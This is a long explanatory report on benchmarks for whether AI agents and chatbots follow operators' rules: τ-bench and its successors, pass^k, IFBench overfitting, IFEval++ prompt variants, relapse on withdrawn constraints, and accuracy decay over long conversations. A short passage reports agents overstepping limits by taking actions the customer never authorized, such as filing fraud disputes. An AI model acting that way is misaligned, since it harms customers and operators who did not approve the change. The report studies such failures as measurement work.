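Breaking a policy has larger consequences when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use software tools, for instance to cancel an order or issue a refund. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives agents a written company policy as the system prompt and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The authors work at Sierra, which sells customer service agents.

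The first version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy doesn't allow it, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. After the conversation, a program scores the agent without a judge model. It compares the database with the only outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes permit, and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information, such as a refund amount.

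An agent can pass a task while breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that returns an item without first asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires. The agent still passes because the database ends up correct.

The τ-bench paper reports that removing the policy from the system prompt lowered GPT-4o's score only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. The retail rules are mostly common sense, so an agent can succeed without relying on them. The airline rules, such as baggage allowances that vary with membership and cabin class, are more arbitrary. The airline score is therefore more relevant to an operator with unusual rules.

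### Passing every time

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task in all of *k* independent runs. If an agent passes *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. (reliable@k, by contrast, changes the wording of the prompt between attempts.)

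Suppose the telephone company tests two assistants on three tasks, with four runs of each.

| Assistant | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% | 56% | 33% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 67% | 67% |

Four runs make six pairs. Assistant A passes both runs in all six pairs on task 1, in three on task 2 and in one on task 3, so its pass^2 is (6/6 + 3/6 + 1/6) ÷ 3, or 56%.

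A customer who asks once faces, on average, a one-in-four chance of failure with either assistant. But B's failures are all on one task, which the company can hand to its staff, while A's are harder to plan for. A related measure, pass@k, counts a task as passed if at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits programming, where one can test several attempts and keep the best, but not customer service, where an agent can't take back a wrong refund and try again.

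In 2024, GPT-4o passed 61.2% of retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of passing a task in all eight runs, was below 25%. The choice of measure can also change which model leads. On a data analysis test in *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Inkling 2 Small ranks first on single runs with 71.3%, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads on pass^5 with 62.5%.

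### From airline rules to 698 documents

The telecom tasks on which Google tested Gemma 4 come from a later version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). It gives tools to the simulated customer as well, so the agent has to guide the customer through steps that it can't perform itself. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the *τ²-Bench* tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must make a correct change. The telephone company would want separate scores for the two, since an agent that refuses too much and an agent that allows too much could have the same total score.

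Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that strong models now routinely score above 80% in single runs on the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% for that model. Errors in the benchmark caused some of the earlier failures. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks that outside users, including Amazon and Anthropic, had helped to identify. Scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable.

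*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking domain added in the 2026 release. Its policy is spread over 698 documents, and the agent has to find the relevant ones. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the domain has 97 tasks, and the agent receives no business rules at the start. Each task draws on an average of 18.6 documents. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, and the agent must notice that the two policies interact and that the order matters.

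| Tasks | Model | Single run | pass^4 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | – | Yao and colleagues |
| Airline, 2024 | GPT-4o | 35.2% | – | Yao and colleagues |
| Airline, "clean" version | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | – | Princeton HAL |
| Banking, at launch | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | Sierra |
| Banking, later | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | Sierra |

Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* lists higher scores for newer models, led by Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3%. Differences in setup could explain some of the gap between these scores and Sierra's.

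If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4% chance of passing every task, it would pass all four runs on only 2% of tasks. Its actual pass^4 is 20.6%, which means that it passes some tasks reliably and fails others almost always, so its failures are more like assistant B's than assistant A's.

An agent may score poorly on the banking tasks because it never found the right document, not because it disobeyed a policy. But even when Sierra gave models the necessary documents, the best reached only about 40% at launch, so search was not the main obstacle. The remaining failures include both misunderstood rules and mistakes in carrying out long procedures, and the total score doesn't separate them.

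The telephone company may also want its assistant to answer calls. GPT-5 completed 85% of the 278 tasks in *τ-Voice* in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio. Sierra reports a range of 26% to 38% with background noise and interruptions. The agent often mishears a name or an email address and can't verify who is calling. A text score is therefore a poor guide to how a voice assistant will perform under the same policy.

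### Doing more than the operator authorized

An agent can also break a rule by doing too much. In the banking tasks, Sierra found that many models took the right actions and then took others without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. Claude Opus 4.7 did this less often than Opus 4.6. The final database check detects these extra actions if they change a record.

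AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis (2026) runs with the software company Zapier, penalizes overreach more explicitly. Its 657 tasks use simulated versions of 40 business applications and cover areas such as finance, sales and support. A model gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but scores zero on the task if it violates any guardrail. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 48.5%. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking tasks in its general index of model ability with this test.

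The scoring suits an operator for whom an unauthorized action is worse than an unfinished task, but it combines both kinds of failure in one score. A model could score 48.6% by rarely breaking guardrails but leaving many tasks unfinished, or by finishing nearly all of them but often breaking guardrails.

### Most failures need no conflict

People who prefer simpler tests can reply that a model has to be able to follow a rule before it can keep following it when a user's request conflicts with it. SysBench's own figures support them. In nearly three quarters of the turns where GPT-4o broke a rule, the user had asked for nothing that contradicted the system prompt. This is partly because most messages in the benchmark don't contradict the system prompt, but the same is presumably true of most messages from real customers.

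ComplexIF, by Xu and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. In its program-checked tasks, the simulated users ask only for content and never for a format, so they can't contradict a constraint. A strong model had solved each of these tasks at least once in eight attempts, but the 14 tested models met every constraint on only 25.1% of them on average. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures by GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks and attributed only a quarter to wrong decisions about the rules. More than half came from wrong details, such as choosing the wrong lamp for an exchange.

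The tests of operator rules also use narrow or artificial rule sets. VerIFY has 28 rules, and the original τ-bench has two policies. GPT-4.1 wrote the policies in the Pluralistic Behavior Suite, rated how realistic they were and judged whether models obeyed them. A language model also drafted many of IHEval's conflicts, although people reviewed them. SysBench starts from real system prompts, but its results are for models from 2024. None of these tests shows how often a current model will break a particular company's rules.

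IHEval limits the force of this reply, because models that followed its simple rules equally well without a conflict differed greatly when the user asked for the opposite. A test without such conflicts can't show which models will keep to an operator's 80-word limit when a customer asks for 300 words.

The telephone company has only three rules, so it can write the missing test itself. Some of its test customers should demand a long explanation, some should ask for help with their signal, and some should tell the assistant to leave out the sentence about the app. A program can check compliance with two of the rules, and staff can check the third by reading the responses. Running each conversation several times would also show whether the assistant fails on the same requests each time or unpredictably.

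## Do gains carry over to new rules and new wordings?

The telephone company's new model gained four points on rules that other people wrote. The gain should extend to the company's own rules if the model learned to follow instructions more carefully, but not if it only got better at IFEval's types of constraint. Researchers call this narrow learning overfitting.

### Fifty-eight types of constraint that IFEval lacks

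*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington that tests for overfitting. A program can check all 58 of its constraint types, none of which appear in IFEval. The researchers collected some from people who use language models and wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. One constraint requires two statements for every question, another requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!), and a third requires every *n*th word to be in French.

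The benchmark has 300 prompts, each a real user request with one or two constraints added. The requests come from the unreleased part of a collection, so that no model could have trained on them. People checked that each request and its constraints made sense together. Scoring is strict and loose, as in IFEval.

Models that did well on IFEval did much worse here. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%, while models with only two billion parameters could already exceed 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models strongly overfit to IFEval's constraints.

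The gap alone doesn't establish overfitting, because IFBench's constraints are also harder. Avoiding commas is easier than keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so even a model with a perfectly general skill would score lower on IFBench. Separating overfitting from difficulty requires changing a model's training and measuring how each score changes.

### What training on checkers does to unfamiliar rules

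Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 29 types of constraint they wrote for training, which overlap with neither IFEval nor IFBench, plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own types. IFEval accuracy was highest when training included all 25. IFBench accuracy depended much less on how many IFEval types were included. A developer who trains on IFEval's types can therefore report a higher IFEval score than a competitor whose model handles unfamiliar rules just as well.

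The two scores can be only loosely connected, as several versions of the same model show. The last column gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to assess answers to general requests.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Preference training on checked responses | 79.7% | 29.3% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on the same prompts | 89.7% | 30.6% | – |
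| Reinforcement learning, final version | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with an added reward for quality | 86.1% | 30.0% | 31.6% |

The second and third versions are ten points apart on IFEval but 1.3 points apart on IFBench, or four prompts out of 300. An operator who chose between them by IFEval score would expect a clear difference, but might find that they follow its own rules about equally well.

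Gains can also carry over, as they did in the final version, which improved by 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench. Other experiments in the study suggest that variety in training helps. Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better on both tests than models trained on prompts with fewer, although no prompt in either test has more than three.

The range of numbers in the training constraints matters too. In one experiment, some models trained on ranges that didn't overlap with the test's, such as sentence limits of 20 to 40 when the test used 1 to 20. These models consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range, while models trained on a wider range that included the test's did about as well or better. A model trained mostly on limits of several hundred words may therefore be worse at keeping to 80.

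Training on one group of constraints also doesn't fully make up for leaving out another. IFEval scores fell most when the researchers left length or keyword constraints out of training, and barely changed when they left out letter case or formatting. The starting model already met 94% of the formatting constraints but only 69% of the length constraints, so it had more to learn about length.

### What the carried-over gain cost

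The final version became worse at ordinary requests. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, and GPT-4.1 preferred the starting model's responses when it judged them without regard to the constraints. In the most extreme example, given a math problem about a flower shop and some required keywords, the trained model only repeats the keywords in bold and never solves the problem.

With the added reward for quality, AlpacaEval recovered almost completely, but IFBench dropped to 30.0%, only 4.5 points above the starting model. Much of the gain on unfamiliar constraints may thus have come from a greater willingness to put the constraint before the task. (The training run with the added reward may also have been shorter.)

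Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base models, which have not yet learned to act as assistants, and had them reason before answering. In all three model families they tried, the version trained from a base model scored lower on IFEval than the version trained from an existing assistant, but higher on IFBench. In the Llama family, the base-model version scored 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench, while the other version scored 92.2% and 44.6%. The researchers credit the reasoning for the higher IFBench scores, though the two versions also had different starting points. A high IFBench score doesn't make a model a usable assistant. The version trained from the Qwen base model scored 53.7% on IFBench but 1.1% on AlpacaEval.

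Even with the same constraints, scores depend on where in the conversation the constraints appear. In IFBench's multi-turn format, the user asks the model to rewrite a finished response to meet a constraint. After training only on such rewrites, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 34.7% on IFBench's single messages, compared with 45.9% after training on single messages. Training on a mixture of both raised the score to 54.8%. Operator rules appear in the system prompt, which these experiments didn't cover.

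### Is IFBench reaching its ceiling too?

Scores on IFBench have risen fast. By June 2026, less than a year after the benchmark's release, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%.

Ai2 argued in May 2026 that IFBench had not saturated. It quoted Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis as saying that most tests in his company's general index stop being useful within about six months. Ai2 created IFBench and so has an interest in this claim, but the scores it published support it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 all have 57 points on the general index. On IFBench, the first two score 77.1% and 73.9%, while the leading Claude models score between 54.3% and 58.6%. IFBench is therefore still informative, since it shows gaps of 15 points or more between models that tie on the general index.

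The differences are harder to interpret now because the 58 constraints and their checkers are public, so developers can train models on them just as they did with IFEval's 25. The Claude models may be worse at unfamiliar rules, or Anthropic may have trained them less on rules of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on ComplexIF's judged tasks, although it had also written them. An operator whose rules are mostly about scope or tone shouldn't reject a model because of a low IFBench score.

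### Ten versions of every prompt

IFEval++, a benchmark by Dong and colleagues, keeps IFEval's types of constraint but varies the prompts. It includes each of the 541 original prompts along with nine "cousin prompts", three for each of three kinds of change. One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep.

| Kind of change | What the new version asks for |
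|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The same article and the same minimum length, in other words |
| Distractor | The same post, but also in plain text with blank lines between paragraphs, which the checker ignores |
| Reconfiguration | The same post with around 450 words |

If the constraint has nothing to adjust, as with "respond in JSON", reconfiguration changes the task instead. One language model wrote the new versions, and another, GPT-5-mini, read the checker's code and removed faulty ones. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini on 900 faulty prompts, and it found 898 of them.

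The model earns credit for a group of *k* versions only if it passes them all:

reliable@k = 1 if the responses to all *k* versions pass, and 0 otherwise.

The score is the average over all groups. With *k* = 1, it is ordinary IFEval accuracy.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. GPT-5 was the most reliable, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on groups of ten versions, a relative drop of 18.3%. The largest relative drop was 61.8%, for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. On the company's two checkable rules, GPT-5 passed all ten versions for 88% of the prompts with word counts and 88% of those with a required ending. GPT-4.1 did so for 48% and 77%.

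Some models ranked differently on IFEval and reliable@10. Gemma 3 27B, for example, was 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval but 7th on reliable@10. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that reliability is a separate property from accuracy. The models in second to eighth place on reliable@10 are only 2.2 points apart, so a small difference in score can move a model several places. Still, Gemma reached that group with an IFEval score of 84.3%, while some of the others in it had scored above 90%.

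### How much of the drop comes from the changed prompts?

Passing all ten prompts in a group is harder than passing one, even for a model unaffected by wording. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%, of groups. If it failed every prompt in some groups and none in the others, it would pass all ten in 95.9% of groups. Its actual score of 78.4% is between these figures, so the drop from 95.9% alone doesn't show that GPT-5 is sensitive to wording.

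The same holds for weaker models. The table compares their scores with the scores we would expect if failures were independent. It also compares them with pass^10, the share of original prompts a model passes in all ten runs, for the models where Dong and colleagues measured it.

| Model | One prompt | Ten prompts, if failures were independent | Ten versions (reliable@10) | Same prompt ten times (pass^10) |
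|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 66% | 78.4% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 44% | 71.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20% | 52.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 4% | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 0.4% | 22.2% | – |

Every model did much better than it would have if its failures were independent, so failures cluster on certain prompts. Large relative drops for weak models are also to be expected arithmetically, because requiring ten passes together reduces a low pass rate by a larger proportion than a high one.

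Independence is only a rough baseline, though, because prompts differ in difficulty. A model that always passes easy prompts and passes hard ones half the time would also score above that baseline, whether or not wording affects the model. Repeating each prompt unchanged gives a better comparison because it includes the same hard prompts. Llama 3.3 70B lost 6.5 points when it had to pass the same prompt ten times, and another 14.6 when the ten prompts differed. Across the four models, varying the prompt lowered scores by 12 to 18 points more than repeating it did. The repeated runs used a setting that makes responses more random, so this difference may understate the effect of the changes.

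There is therefore some real fragility, but little of it seems to concern wording. Dong and colleagues also scored each kind of change separately, using the original and its three variants:

| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |

Rephrasing lowered Llama's score by about 3 points, while adding a distractor and changing the numbers each lowered it by about 12. The latter two changes often make the task harder, since a distractor is one more requirement to satisfy and "around 450 words" is stricter than "at least 400". Skill with a rule thus carries over fairly well to new wordings, but less well to new numbers and additional requirements.

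The telephone company therefore needn't worry much about how it phrases its word limit, but it should test the exact limit it plans to use, together with its other rules. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues varied the requested length between 50 and 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could cause Qwen3-8B to fail many prompts.

The rest of the system prompt can also affect scores. Giving a model an unrelated persona lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, though one persona that clearly hurt Qwen3-8B's performance had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. A system prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions better didn't help. IFEval scores usually come from runs without an operator's system prompt, so they may somewhat overstate performance for a company that gives its assistant a name and personality.

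Developers can also train for reliable@10. When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, its reliable@10 score declined slightly, but training on further variants of the IFEval prompts raised it from about 35% to more than 45%. They had removed only exact copies of the test prompts from the training data, so the model practiced on prompts much like those in the test. If a developer did the same, a higher reliable@10 would be no better evidence of general skill than a higher IFEval score.

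### Better at obeying rules, worse at dropping them

Gains may also fail to carry over to conversations in which users add, change and withdraw constraints. Varshney and Yadav tested this by training models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measuring them on such conversations. Before each run, they recorded their hypotheses and success criteria, and they reported where the models fell short. They trained the models on 12 types of constraint, and the main test included 6 more that were not used in training.

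One version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained only on single messages with checkable constraints. This training also helped in conversations, where the model's persistence, the share of current constraints it obeyed, rose from 80% to 85%. Its relapse, the share of withdrawn constraints it kept applying, rose from 13% to 16%, but the margins of error overlap, so this increase could be chance.

Other versions of the model showed the same pattern more clearly. Varshney and Yadav trained one version to list the current and withdrawn constraints before each response. On familiar types of constraint, the list was entirely correct 92% of the time. But in the main test, this version went back to obeying 25% of withdrawn constraints, almost twice the original model's rate. Varshney and Yadav interpret this to mean that training a model to obey constraints makes it harder for the model to stop obeying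 them. IFEval can't detect this problem because its tests use single prompts, so no rule is later withdrawn.

The full method, StateWise, adds a step to reduce relapse. The model writes responses, checkers identify those that still apply a withdrawn rule, and training teaches the model to prefer responses without that mistake. Relapse fell to 9%, and the share of conversations without any violation or relapse rose from 29% to 37%.

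That gain was much larger in conversations that used only the constraint types and phrasings from training, where success rose by 28 points, from 27.5% to 55.4%. With new phrasings and tasks, success rose by about 10 points. The size of the gain that carries over is uncertain because a second training run of the same model gained 19 points on the main test instead of 8.

Meanwhile, the model's IFEval score fell from 72.5% to 66.0%, and its third-turn accuracy on Multi-IF fell by about as much. IFEval includes many types of constraint the model hadn't practiced, and Multi-IF never withdraws a constraint. A company that relied on IFEval would have rejected this version, even if its customers often changed their minds.

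### Mixing the old and new model

Varshney and Yadav tried to recover the lost points by blending the original model with the trained one. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and they moved each weight only part of the way from its old value to its new one:

blended weight = old weight + α × (new weight − old weight)

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fully trained one. If training changed a weight from 2.0 to 3.0, α = 0.5 sets it to 2.5. Blending requires no further training.

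| Model | Conversation success | Persistence | Relapse | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (α = 0) | 29.0% | 79.9% | 13.0% | 72.5% | 40.0% |
| α = 0.5 | 41.3% | 88.5% | 15.2% | 70.6% | 40.7% |
| α = 0.75 | 39.7% | 85.7% | 12.5% | 68.6% | 37.4% |
| StateWise (α = 1) | 37.0% | 83.4% | 9.4% | 66.0% | 33.6% |

The half-and-half blend recovered most of the loss on IFEval and all of it on Multi-IF, but lost the improvement in relapse. Varshney and Yadav had decided in advance that a successful blend must stay within two points of the original on IFEval and relapse clearly less often. Neither blend met both conditions.

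The best model depends on who sets the rules. The telephone company never withdraws its word limit mid-conversation, so persistence matters most for its rules, and the half-and-half blend has the highest persistence. The fully trained model would suit a writing assistant better, since users of a writing assistant often revise their requests. The original model ranks first on IFEval, so choosing by IFEval score would select neither of these models.

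These results come from small models in scripted conversations, with formatting rules that a program can check. Varshney and Yadav note that stronger models may rarely relapse in the first place. The results still show that training can move a model's IFEval score and its success with changing rules in opposite directions.

### Rankings carry over better than gains

There is also evidence that instruction-following tests measure something in common. Xu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between seven open models' scores on ComplexIF and IFBench. Because ComplexIF takes its checkable constraints from IFBench, this shows that performance carries over to new requests and longer conversations, but not whether it carries over to new types of rule.

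The comparison between ComplexIF's checkable and judged tasks is more relevant, because the two sets contain different kinds of constraint. Across all 14 models, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.92, so a model that is good at exact word counts also tends to be good at keeping a tone or a persona. But the models range from one with 4 billion parameters to some of the strongest available, and almost any two tests would rank such a group similarly. Among the stronger models, the order did change. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the checkable tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 led on the judged ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was sixth on the checkable tasks and third on the judged ones.

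Larger and better-trained models tend to do better on every test, so their scores move together. That correlation also doesn't show that extra practice on one set of rules will improve a model's performance on another, as the versions of Tülu 3 with a ten-point difference on IFEval illustrate. The company can use IFEval or IFBench to avoid a weak model, but it can't assume that a four-point gain between two versions will carry over to its own rules.

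### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tested whether models that improved on IFEval also improved on private rules written by an operator. Such a comparison would answer the question much more directly. Several operators would contribute their rules and typical conversations, which would stay unpublished so that developers couldn't train on them. Researchers would then test successive versions of many models on IFEval and on the private rules, using the same setup and judge for each version. If larger gains on IFEval consistently came with larger gains on the private rules, operators could trust IFEval, the cheaper test.

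New versions of a model usually differ from old ones in many ways, so even a strong relationship wouldn't show that training on checkers caused the improvement. Operators mainly need a prediction and may not care about the cause. To learn whether the training itself carries over, developers would have to compare versions of one model that differ only in that training, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with Tülu 3, but test them on operators' rules.

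The closest evidence is the in-house test in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, but it comes from a single company. The telephone company could collect better evidence for itself by setting aside a few hundred private conversations and running every new version of its model on them. After several releases, it could see whether the announced gains had predicted how well the model followed the company's own rules.

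## Do models lose rules over time, or only when rules pile up?

Suppose the telephone company's assistant keeps its first reply under the 80-word limit, but its tenth runs to 120 words. The limit may have lost influence because nobody has mentioned it for nine turns. Or the customer may have since asked for a case number in every reply and no technical terms, which gives the model five rules to follow instead of three and makes it more likely to break one. The company should repeat its rules in the first case and use fewer of them in the second.

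Multi-IF adds a constraint with every turn, so it can't show whether models lose rules over time or only when rules pile up. Two 2026 studies come closer to separating these explanations, but their results appear to disagree. Canaverde and colleagues saw accuracy fall over 50 turns even with a single constraint, while Xu and colleagues saw no effect of conversation length between four and ten turns.

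### One constraint for fifty turns

For SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues took constraints from a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They kept a constraint only if it made sense for at least 70 of 100 sample tasks and models usually failed to meet it without being asked. The second condition matters because a model can't visibly lose a rule it would follow anyway. The final 1,446 constraints include "Don't use any pronouns", "Include a poetic ending" and "Use academic style".

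The researchers then took descriptions of 200 people from Persona Hub, an existing collection, and had a language model write 50 questions for each, following the person through a day. No question depends on an earlier answer, so every model receives the same questions but continues from its own responses. The researchers used each set of questions seven times with different constraints, which makes 1,400 conversations and 70,000 scored responses per model. They introduced the constraints in five ways, two of which have both a five-turn and a ten-turn version. The table shows how many points per-turn accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 50.

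| How the constraints arrive | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Three at the start | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| One, replaced every ten turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| One at the start, two more added ten turns apart | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| Random additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 |

The average covers ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight commercial model that had the best overall results. Canaverde and colleagues write the falls as percentages, but they are percentage points. Each test has 200 conversations, so accuracy moves in steps of half a point, and nearly all the falls for single models are multiples of 0.5. For constraints added over time, the researchers also give an average of 63%, which apparently combines the five-turn and ten-turn versions.

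The abstract's numbers are much smaller and close to Gemini's results: more than 11% for one constraint, over 40% for several and more than 9% for random changes. Someone who read only the abstract would think a typical model loses 11 points on a single constraint, but the average loss was 26.

That single-constraint result is the important one because rules piling up can't explain it. All eleven models lost accuracy, from 4.5 points for GLM-4.7-Flash to 54.5 for Gemma 3 4B. The judge model probably didn't cause the decline. It checks one response against one constraint at a time, so its error rate should be about the same at turn 50 as at turn 1.

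Truncated input may explain part of the fall for some models. When a conversation grew too long for a model to process, the test software kept only the most recent part, which cut the first message, where the constraint is. GPT-oss-120B's conversations averaged 95,000 tokens and varied widely, while most of the tested models can process between 128,000 and 256,000, so the constraint was probably missing from its longest conversations. Gemini can process more than a million tokens, so its fall must have another cause.

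The larger fall with three constraints may be due to arithmetic. If a model's accuracy on one constraint drops from 90% to 64%, its chance of meeting three independent constraints drops from 73% to 26%, a fall of 47 points, even though the model has become no worse at combining constraints. The actual fall averaged 38 points.

When constraints arrived one at a time, some of the drop in accuracy could be due to the increase from one constraint to three. But from turn 21, three constraints applied in both tests, and accuracy was lower when they had arrived ten turns apart, so the number of constraints can't explain that difference. Canaverde and colleagues suspect that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the later ones.

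Replacing a constraint brought accuracy back to roughly its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't stop a model from following a rule it has just received. But accuracy then often fell faster than it had at the beginning. At turn 50, when the current constraint was only ten turns old, average accuracy was 23 points lower than at turn 1. That drop is almost as large as the one over a whole conversation with a single constraint. One possible reason is that the history by then contains dozens of responses written under other rules. Robinette and colleagues found in VerIFY that earlier responses strongly affect whether a model obeys, but nobody has tested this explanation on SEQUOR.

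### Three constraints in ten turns

Xu and colleagues designed ComplexIF to vary the number of constraints and the number of turns independently. A program checks 1,245 of its tasks, which have one to three constraints and four to ten user messages. The first constraint is always in the opening message, and any others come later. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier responses, and the tested model writes the final one, which has to meet every constraint. Another 1,471 tasks have up to 20 criteria each, most of which a judge model has to check.

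Some random combinations of constraints are impossible to satisfy. The researchers therefore gave the model that wrote the history up to eight attempts at the final response, and kept a task only if at least one attempt met every constraint. If that model succeeds on 5% of attempts, the task has a 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, chance of being kept. At a success rate of 30%, the chance is 94%. The filter thus keeps many hard tasks, but a low score can't be due to contradictory instructions.

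The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the program-checked tasks. These are the averages for all 14, with the pass rates one would expect if a model's failures were independent:

| Constraints | Tasks | Single constraints met | Tasks passed, if failures were independent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 457 | 40.1% | 17% | 20.5% |
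| 3 | 215 | 37.6% | 6% | 12.5% |

Each added constraint multiplies the pass rate by about the same number, since 20.5 ÷ 33.4 and 12.5 ÷ 20.5 are both roughly 0.61. For *k* constraints,

pass rate ≈ 33.4% × 0.61^(*k* − 1).

The pass rate falls because each added constraint is another chance to fail. Individual constraints don't become harder when there are more of them, as the third column shows. One can read 0.61 as the chance that a response meets one more constraint after meeting the others. This is higher than the 33% to 40% for constraints in general because failures cluster. Xu and colleagues attribute the clustering to differences between tasks, since in some tasks every constraint is hard to meet. A response that has met two constraints probably comes from an easier task, so it is more likely than average to meet a third.

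The factor may understate how much an extra rule lowers the pass rate. The three groups contain different tasks, and three difficult constraints together would rarely survive the eight attempts. The three-constraint tasks therefore probably contain easier constraints, which would also explain why models meet individual constraints slightly more often in those tasks. The factor was similar for most models, strong or weak. Twelve of the 14 passed three-constraint tasks about a third as often as single-constraint tasks, while the two Gemini models passed them about half as often.

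*When Instructions Multiply* uses the same 216 writing tasks throughout and attaches between one and ten compatible instructions to each. Each task and its instructions appear in a single message. For all ten models tested, the share of responses that met every instruction fell steadily as the number of instructions rose. A formula fitted to results with up to nine instructions predicted the results with ten to within about three points. Adding instructions therefore lowers accuracy predictably even within a single message. The same happens with rules that need a judge. In ComplexIF's judged tasks, models passed 75.7% of those with one to three criteria, but only 28.3% of those with 15 to 20.

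Reasoning before answering helps. Turning on reasoning mode raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%, although its responses used about eight times as many tokens. Increasing the model's size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters added only about seven points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model can use the extra text to plan around the constraints and check them before answering.

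Conversation length, by contrast, had no visible effect. Between four and ten turns, the share of models that solved a task rose by 0.53 points per turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the true change could well be zero. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final response. Xu and colleagues conclude that models track the constraints but can't satisfy all of them at once.

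### How both results can be true

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | SEQUOR | ComplexIF, program-checked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 turns | 4 to 10 turns |
| Earlier responses | The tested model's own | Written by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Scored responses | All | Only the last |
| One constraint on its own | Usually met at first | Met a third of the time |
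| Models | Ten open models and a lightweight Gemini | 14, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 |

Length is the simplest explanation, and Xu and colleagues note that much longer conversations may behave differently. In SEQUOR, the average loss on one constraint is about half a point per turn, and Gemini's is about a fifth of a point. At that rate, Gemini would lose little more than a point between turns four and ten. ComplexIF's 95% confidence interval for the change per turn runs from about −0.4 to +1.4 points, which narrowly excludes SEQUOR's average decline but is compatible with Gemini's. This comparison assumes that accuracy falls at a constant rate, which is only roughly true. Finding no effect over six turns is therefore weak evidence that there is none over fifty.

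Scoring every turn also makes a decline easier to detect. SEQUOR compares the same constraint in the same conversation at turn 1 and turn 50. ComplexIF has to compare short conversations with different, longer ones, and its tasks vary widely in difficulty. In the analyzed set, 36% of the tasks were solved by no model and 4% by every model. That variation could easily hide a small effect of length.

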